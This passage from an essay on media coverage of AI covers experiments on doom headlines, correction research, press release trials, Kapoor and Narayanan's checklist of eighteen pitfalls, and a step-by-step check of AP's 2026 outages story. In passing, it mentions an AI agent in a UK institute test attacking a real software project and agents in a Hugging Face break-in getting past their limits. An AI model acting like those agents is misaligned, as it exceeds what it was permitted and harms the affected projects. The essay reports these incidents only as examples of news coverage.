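AI coverage may not follow the same pattern. A vaccine story bears on one decision that almost every adult faced within a few months, whereas AI stories bear on many smaller ones, such as whether to trust a chatbot's medical advice, which degree to choose or how to vote on a data centre. The study still supports paying more attention to popular true stories that leave out denominators than to obscure false ones.

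### Do extinction headlines distract people?

Critics of doom coverage often claim that it draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All the participants were in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Each read five headlines with opening text about catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group, who read none. The headlines came from real stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject would differ.

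The table compares people who read the catastrophe headlines with those who read nothing. An asterisk marks differences that were still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
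| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about anything else. The one result that suggests distraction, the drop of 0.42, narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger experiment that followed. In every group in that experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe.

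This is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed supply of worry, but it doesn't settle the whole complaint. Bode is mainly concerned with what newspapers cover, and a front page can have only one lead story. Legislatures also have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after people read five headlines, so their study can't show how weeks of coverage affect a newsroom's budget or a government's plans. They also finished it more than two years before Coxon resigned, when many people knew less about AI.

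Experiments of this kind make up a small part of the research on public opinion. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, 12.4 per cent on survey experiments and 3.2 per cent, or about eight studies, on news analysis. A survey can show that people who follow AI news are more worried, but not whether the news worried them or worried people seek it out. Chen and colleagues' experiment with videos and Inie and colleagues' experiment with product descriptions avoid that problem, but neither used news stories.

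### Do corrections work?

Experiments on corrections, though not about AI, have found that reminding people of a false headline before correcting it improves both their memory and the accuracy of their beliefs. In a typical experiment, people read a mixture of true and false headlines, later see corrections of the false ones, and then try to recall the true version. Kemp, Loaiza and Wahlheim (2022) confirmed the earlier findings on reminders in two experiments, reported in *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy*. These results are encouraging because psychologists once feared that repeating a false claim in order to correct it would make the claim more familiar and so more believable.

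Other results point the same way:

- In *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory*, people remembered true headlines slightly better when those headlines corrected a false one they had already seen. Familiarity with the false version did no overall harm.
- In *Memory and belief updating following complete and partial reminders of fake news*, some people still recalled the false detail after the correction. On average, though, people gave true details that they recalled higher ratings for accuracy than false ones. The false details that persisted tended to come from headlines that had seemed more believable at the start.
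- In *Combatting rumors around the French election*, 217 people read fact-checking articles whose headlines either asked whether a rumour was true or denied it. The form of the headline made no difference to how well they remembered the main point.

*Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* describes an experiment in which people who saw a reminder were also more likely to remember that there had been a correction. This suggests that newspapers should publish a note stating the original error next to the correct version, because a silent change to the text doesn't tell readers what to update.

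These experiments replace a false detail with a true one, but a misleading AI story may contain nothing false, so its readers have to revise a conclusion they drew themselves. For example, if a newspaper adds that the files in a story about an AI agent were dummies, readers have to work out that the agent may never have taken anything from a real office. That might be harder than learning that a number was wrong. Ecker's headline experiment gives some reason to think so, because his readers struggled to set aside a first impression even when they had the full facts.

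The experimenters also showed the correction to everyone who had seen the error, but outside a laboratory, readers may never come across it. In *Selective Exposure to Misinformation* (2018), Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler combined a survey with records of Americans' web browsing around the 2016 election and found that fact-checks of false news almost never reached the people who had read it. That study concerned partisan websites, whose readers may be especially unlikely to visit a fact-checker.

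Past AI stories give little reason to expect better. The claim that 95 per cent of company AI projects fail drew detailed criticism within weeks of appearing, but writers were still repeating it more than a year later. The New York Times added its note about Medvi to the profile about a week after publication, so anyone who read the article on the first day would have learned of the note only by returning to it or coming across another outlet's report of the change.

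## What makes coverage more accurate, and how to check a story

Corrections seldom reach the people who read the original story, so the accuracy of AI coverage depends mostly on what happens before publication. Researchers have tested one remedy, more cautious press releases, in a randomised trial. The evidence for the other remedies comes mainly from individual stories in which they would have caught an error.

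### Caveats in press releases

Exaggerated press releases and exaggerated news tend to occur together, but this correlation doesn't prove that better releases would improve the news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested whether they would in a trial reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine British press offices sent them 312 draft releases about health research.

The researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested rewording the headline and main claim to match the evidence, so that a release about a correlation might read "drinking wine may increase cancer risk". For another, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could establish cause. A third group received both suggestions. For the control group, they suggested only a synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any change. The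 researchers then collected 2,257 news stories based on the releases.

The table makes two comparisons. The first follows the random groups, and the second compares releases by their final wording, whoever wrote it.

| What the news story did | Suggestion made | No suggestion | Release had the wording | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
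| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Stated whether the study could establish cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

Only comparisons between the randomly assigned groups can establish cause, and the differences between those groups were small. The difference in headlines was statistically significant, and it came from the group that received both suggestions. One reason for the weak effect is that press offices had already become more careful. Even without a suggestion, 82 per cent of the main claims in the final releases matched the evidence. The offices also rejected about four in ten of the proposed caveats.

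The gaps in the second comparison are much larger, but they might arise because a study's obvious weaknesses make both the press officer and the reporter cautious. That explanation is less convincing for the last row, where reporters almost never told readers whether a study could establish cause unless the release had done so, and even then four in five stories left it out.

The trial found no sign that caution reduces news coverage, as press officers may fear it does. In the random groups, 55 per cent of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more cautious claims. Of the releases that contained a statement about cause, 66 per cent made the news, compared with 52 per cent of those without one, though that comparison was not randomised.

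Better press releases can improve the news only so far. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* estimated how much the news should have improved after the share of releases that overstated a causal claim fell from 28 to 13 per cent. About 70 per cent of stories overstate the claim when the release does, and about 15 per cent when it doesn't, so the share of overstated stories should have fallen from about 30 to about 22 per cent. The measured share fell from 30 to 20 per cent, a difference that chance could also explain. An estimated 40 per cent of the scientific papers in the sample already drew causal conclusions from correlations, and a press officer who copied them faithfully would have passed the error on.

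Adams and colleagues infer that journalists respond more to how confident a claim sounds than to the study's design. If so, other kinds of caveat should also carry over into the news, though they say this still needs to be confirmed. A developer announcing an AI test could put "in a simulation" or "in 10 of 122 runs" in the first sentence. METR put a similar caveat in the chart title for its programming trial.

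### Remedies inside the newsroom

A specialist reporter is more likely to know what to ask. A reporter who had covered AI tests might have asked Colonel Hamilton how many times the Air Force had run his drone simulation, or checked whether Google's training data included Bengali. But the right specialism depends on the story. The New York Times' profile of Medvi did not mention an FDA warning letter and a lawsuit, which a health or consumer reporter would probably have looked for sooner than an expert on language models. Specialists also depend on continued access to the companies they cover.

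Outside technical review means showing the relevant passages to an expert who has no stake in the story. A reviewer could have caught the thousandfold error in Karen Hao's book with one division. A reviewer of the claim that 95 per cent of company AI pilots fail could have asked how many of the companies had run one. Both checks are quick, but a reporter with an hour left may not find anyone to make them. The reviewer should check the facts and methods but not be able to veto the story's conclusions, especially if the reviewer works for a company in the same business.

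Checking quotations with the people quoted catches mishearings. It does little to prevent selective reporting, because Andy Jassy could have confirmed every word of three very different stories about Amazon's layoffs. Reporters would catch more by reading their paraphrase to the source or describing the point that the quotation will support. However, an executive might use the call to take back an embarrassing but accurate remark.

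A link to the primary document helps anyone who opens it, including reporters who might otherwise copy a mistake. Critics of the 95 per cent figure, for example, could not at first find the report behind it. A link doesn't help people who read only the headline, so it can't make up for leaving a condition out of the text.

The experiments described earlier support visible corrections, though they studied false details, not misleading selections of facts. Visible corrections also take little work. For example, a note at the end of a document can list what changed and when, so that someone who relied on the first version knows what to reconsider.

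Newsroom rules make good practice depend less on individual reporters being careful. A rule could require reporters to say how many times an AI test was run when they report its result, or to disclose their publisher's deals with AI companies, as Vox does. But rules can also make a mistake standard practice. The Associated Press rule on describing AI gives reporters sound practical advice, but it treats disputed questions about thinking and understanding as settled.

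### Eighteen pitfalls

The best-known checklist for AI stories is *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2022). *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the blog post that introduced it, describes their analysis of more than 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. They sorted the recurring faults into four groups.

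| Group | Pitfalls |
|---|---|
| Flawed comparisons with people | 1. Attributing agency to AI<br>2. Suggestive images, such as humanoid robots<br>3. Comparison with human intelligence<br>4. Comparison with human skills |
| Exaggerated, incorrect or untestable claims | 5. Hyperbole<br>6. Uncritical comparison with historical changes, such as electricity<br>7. Unjustified claims about future progress<br>8. False claims about what a tool can do<br>9. Incorrect claims about what a study reports<br>10. Deep-sounding terms for banal actions |
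| Uncritical use of interested sources | 11. Treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral<br>12. Reusing terms from publicity material |
| Limitations not addressed | 13. No discussion of limitations<br>14. Limitations played down, for instance by leaving them to the end<br>15. Presenting people who raise limitations as "skeptics"<br>16. Downplaying human labour<br>17. Performance figures without uncertainty or caveats<br>18. Calling AI an inscrutable black box, which draws attention away from its developers' choices |

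Kapoor and Narayanan also published annotated copies of some articles. They noted 19 problems in a New York Times feature from December 2019 about Bakpax, a program that marked homework. The Times wrote that its "auto-grader teaches itself how to score", but the program compared pupils' answers with correct answers that somebody had entered. The Times also cited a study to support a claim that machine-learning systems could teach better than human tutors, but the study never mentions machine learning. Most of the quotations came from company spokespeople, and phrases such as "auto-grade" also appeared on the company's website. The article gave little space to the teachers who wrote and digitised the assignments.

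Anyone can check these points against the study and the product. Kapoor and Narayanan add that Bakpax shut down in May 2022 and call this "hardly a surprise", given how many educational technology products have failed. The shutdown is weaker evidence against the article, since start-ups close for many reasons and an accurate article could describe a company that later failed.

The blog post doesn't explain how the 50 articles were chosen, so the checklist can't show how common each fault was. The checklist is meant to help reporters and readers, but the post reports no test of whether reporters who use it write better stories or whether readers who know it draw better conclusions.

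### The checklist in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan published the checklist on 30 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but much of it still applies. Reporters fell into the eleventh pitfall when they treated a company's videos of Devin, the supposed AI software engineer, as a neutral test. The claim that Medvi had "two employees" left out the doctors and pharmacists at another company, which is an example of the sixteenth pitfall. The later complaint that headlines about "rogue" models excused OpenAI's decisions matches the eighteenth.

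The first pitfall is now the most outdated. It is describing AI systems as acting "independent of human supervision", or implying that they may soon be able to. The example is a sentence about AI starting to take over the marking of homework. A reporter who avoided describing unsupervised action would have misreported the UK institute's July test, because nobody was watching live when an agent attacked a real software project. A better rule for 2026 would be to report what the agent did, who started it and with what instructions, and who was supposed to be watching.

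The warning against comparing AI with human skill also needs revising. Kapoor and Narayanan objected to a CNN report that AI might diagnose disease as well as medical specialists, because the software performed only a small part of a diagnosis. That objection still holds. But when an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove, both have faced the same problem and the same standard of success. METR's trials had to compare programmers working with and without AI to find out whether the tools helped. Reporters can make such comparisons fairly if they name the task and conditions and don't extend the result to a whole profession.

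A claim can be unjustified and still come true, as the example for the seventh pitfall shows. A 2021 New York Times article said chatbots were clumsy but would "eventually become truly conversational". Kapoor and Narayanan were right that the article gave no evidence for this prediction. But a reader of their checklist who took "unjustified" to mean "unlikely" would have been badly surprised within months.

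They also wrote that widely discussed stories about AI wiping out humanity overshadow present harms such as bias. In later experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this effect in individual readers.

### What a checklist for hype can miss

Nearly every item on the list is about making AI seem too capable, so a story that understates AI's abilities can pass. Tyler Austin Harper, for example, claims that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. His claim attributes no agency to the software, repeats no company's publicity and dwells on limitations. The eighth pitfall, false claims about what a tool can do, might cover it if read broadly, but Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation and example are about exaggeration.

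The checklist works better when a dismissive story rests on a study or a number. The ninth and seventeenth pitfalls apply equally well to the 95 per cent failure rate and the claim that AI slows programmers by 19 per cent. Other items need a matching item for dismissive stories.

| Pitfall in the checklist | Counterpart in a dismissive story | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Treating company spokespeople as neutral | Treating professional critics as neutral | A radio report on AI hype that interviewed only critics |
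| Unjustified claims about future progress | Unjustified claims that progress will stop | Harper's "will not" |
| Presenting critics as "skeptics" | Presenting people who see rapid progress as fans | Futurism's "AI bros" |
| No discussion of limitations | No discussion of what the system did | An account of the Hugging Face break-in that omitted how the agents got past their limits |

An editor could use both columns on every story. Otherwise, a newsroom that distrusts enthusiasm may accept a dismissive claim without asking for evidence.

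### MIT Technology Review's attempt at repair

Some publications have tried to correct the overall picture, not just individual stories. MIT Technology Review's *Hype Correction*, a package of articles on the 2025 reset in expectations about AI, was a finalist for a journalism award. According to the magazine's award entry, Will Douglas Heaven opened the package with an essay giving four conclusions about the state of AI, and James O'Donnell used Sam Altman's own statements to examine his influence. Other contributors wrote about what an AI bubble might look like, how programmers used AI tools, and whether AI would replace lawyers.

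This approach has clear strengths. The article on programming covered how developers used the tools and whether they became more productive, which are better questions than whether AI is wonderful or useless. Michelle Kim distinguished the present from an uncertain future in her answer on lawyers, which the entry summarizes as "not yet, and maybe not ever." Kim was a Tarbell fellow, so her article is also slight evidence against the suspicion that funding from people worried about advanced AI produces only alarming stories.

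The name is a weakness because it gives readers the direction of the error before they have seen the evidence. Many claims about AI products were inflated in 2025, but Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with results and found that most forecasters underestimated what AI would go on to achieve. A correction could be right about that year's products and still leave readers unprepared for the next year's. In its own bid for a prize, the magazine says that Heaven's essay avoided both "scaremongering and boosterism". A fairer test would compare the expectations in the package with what had happened a year later.

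### Checking one story

A reader can check an AI story without technical training by taking these steps:

1. Write down the belief that the headline suggests.
2. List the facts that the story gives in support of it.
3. Find the primary documents.
4. Restore the missing conditions and denominators.
5. Ask who supplied each fact and what they stood to gain.
6. Ask whether the same facts would exist if the opposite were true.
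7. Look for later reports and corrections.

In November 2026, several large organisations had computer failures within a week, and AP published Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The headline ended with the question of whether this could be "the new normal". Readers would assume that AI was in the headline for a reason, and many would conclude that it was causing more and more outages.

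The story covers seven outages. The table gives the cause that AP reported for each and any connection with AI.

| Organisation | Reported cause | Reported connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix first deployed in the summer | Microsoft denied one |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A malfunction in its network | None |
| United Airlines | A system outage | None |
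| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | None |
| Apple | An internal update | None |
| Marriott | A technical issue | None |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, which the US director of national intelligence linked to security patches | Indirect |

The NSA, a US intelligence agency, was the only one of the seven with a reported link. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up afterwards, including at the NSA.

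Grantham-Philips and colleagues supplied much of the missing context. In their third paragraph, they attribute the problems to apparently routine updates, patches and malfunctions, and report that the government saw "zero" indication that the problems were linked or that there had been an attack. In the fourth, they explain that AI finds flaws and that the rush to patch them can cause failures. They end with Senator Mark Warner's view that the disruptions were probably unintended consequences of making systems safer. Reading the first four paragraphs of this story would correct most of the false impression its headline gives.

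"Raising the stakes" is also defensible, since AI can make a failure more serious without causing it. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), published in The Week, is harder to read that way, because answering yes or no means accepting that AI drove the outages. The Canadian site CP24 ran the Associated Press story under its original headline but titled the web page "Tech outages: Can they be avoided in interconnected world?", so someone who saw only that title would not have thought of AI.

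### Documents and denominators

AP's story linked mostly to other AP stories, but two of its links led to primary material: a Microsoft executive's post about the outage and an official warning about a flaw in the programming language Java. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) later gave a fuller account. It attributes the failure to a hidden Windows defect that surfaced when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft Teams traffic had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft had tested the July update mainly on weaker machines, where the defect was less severe. Each server that failed passed its traffic to the next, and within two hours more than 80 per cent had stopped responding.

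This fully explains the failure without involving any AI system. It leaves open whether an AI tool helped write the faulty update, which readers in 2026 might reasonably wonder. Microsoft's statement that the outage did not stem from "AI / agents" may cover that possibility, but AP's reporters could not find out what the July fix was for.

The primary documents can also be less informative than the news. The NSA's statement mentions only "scheduled routine maintenance". The connection with PHP, which is the story's only link to AI, comes from Clayton and from several sources who spoke to CBS, as reported in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

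Readers can't judge whether outages are "piling up" without knowing how many major outages happen in an ordinary week, and AP's story does not give that number. Suppose that outages of this size happen at random. If the average is two a week, seven or more would fall in the same week about once every four years, but if the average is three, that would happen once or twice a year.

Fortune came closer to an accurate account in Gioino (2026), *‘The whole internet screams at once’*. Downdetector, a service that collects users' complaints about websites and apps, had logged 6.4 million reports in the United States in a week. But its research chief called the cluster "a bit of a coincidence" and saw a falling trend. The 6.4 million figure is a count of complaints, so one failure at a popular service can add more to it than dozens of failures elsewhere. Beside the article, Fortune promoted an earlier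 one whose headline described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI".

The security journalist Zack Whittaker (2026) raised another possibility in the title *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* After two or three dramatic failures, reporters look for a fourth. Trouble signing in to Marriott's website might not have made national news in a quieter week. Whittaker also recalls that people usually ask first whether hackers caused a big outage, and that in more than a decade of reporting the answer has almost always been no.

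### Sources and the opposite case

The affected organisations supplied most of the explanations, and all of them had reasons to prefer an innocent one. Charles Lamanna, who published Microsoft's account on X, is the company's executive vice president for Copilot, agents and platform, so it would have been especially awkward for him if an AI agent had been responsible. Government officials also had reason to reassure the public. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the events distinct and "different in their causation", but that the NSA gave no details beyond its statement.

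The FAA case offers a better check because the people involved blamed one another. The maker of the newly installed router said in November that the device had "functioned as it was configured by the installer" (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, later described an incompatibility between two types of router. The Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, faulted L3Harris for responding too slowly. If AI had caused the failure, at least one of them would probably have gained by saying so. None of them did, which is more convincing evidence that AI was not the cause than a single company's denial would be.

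Hanson's article also shows how a reporter can handle a source with a stake in the story. Its section "What the Statement Leaves Out" lists what L3Harris had not explained, including why the problem spread across the country and how long it took to trace. A note at the end discloses that Newsweek's staff used an AI assistant to produce the story.

The sixth step applies the likelihood ratio informally. If AI had no effect on outages, large organisations would still install updates every week, some updates would fail, and reporters in 2026 would still ask experts about AI. The list of seven outages is therefore almost no evidence that AI causes them. The NSA case is stronger evidence, because without the flaws that AI helped to find, the agency might have had no urgent patch to install. The experts AP quoted on AI-assisted hacking were discussing a real danger, but no organisation on the list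 had reported an attack.

A reader can now replace the belief from the first step with a narrower one, that AI contributed indirectly to one of the seven outages and probably not to the FAA's. How much it contributed to the rest, if at all, is unknown. It is also unclear whether such outages are becoming more common.

### Later versions

The explanation of the FAA failure changed as the investigation went on. *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) reported that, a day after the agency halted flights, Duffy blamed a faulty router. On 1 December, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a fuller account, which AP reported in *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (MPR News, 2026). Technicians had tried and failed to install the device in October. On 13 November they forced the installation through, although a flaw in a fibre-optic line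 was preventing the router from working properly. The router flooded the network with messages and disrupted 17 control centres. Someone who had read only the first report would have blamed the equipment and not known about the decision to go ahead with the installation.

The same AP report includes L3Harris's reassuring claim that it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. Hanson quotes the company's wording as "largely without service interruption". Both statements can be true, because a fault at one site need not affect air traffic, but readers can tell from "largely" that some upgrades did go wrong.

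AP also revised its original outages story. In the 25 November version, Grantham-Philips and colleagues added a mention of a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system to the opening paragraph. The government's "zero" statement, made by officials a week before news of the breach, stayed two paragraphs below. A reader who stopped there could think the government was denying the attack, because AP distinguishes the two only further down.

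The revision also changed some dates. AP first placed the Microsoft outage "late last week" and then on 11 November, while Microsoft's report gives 12 November. Both versions quote a London professor, Raj Rajarajan, as having said "last week" that more incidents were likely as AI spread. In the first version, "last week" meant the week of the Microsoft and FAA failures. The revision came out six days later and kept the phrase, which moved his remark to the following week, as if he had made it after the failures at JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA.
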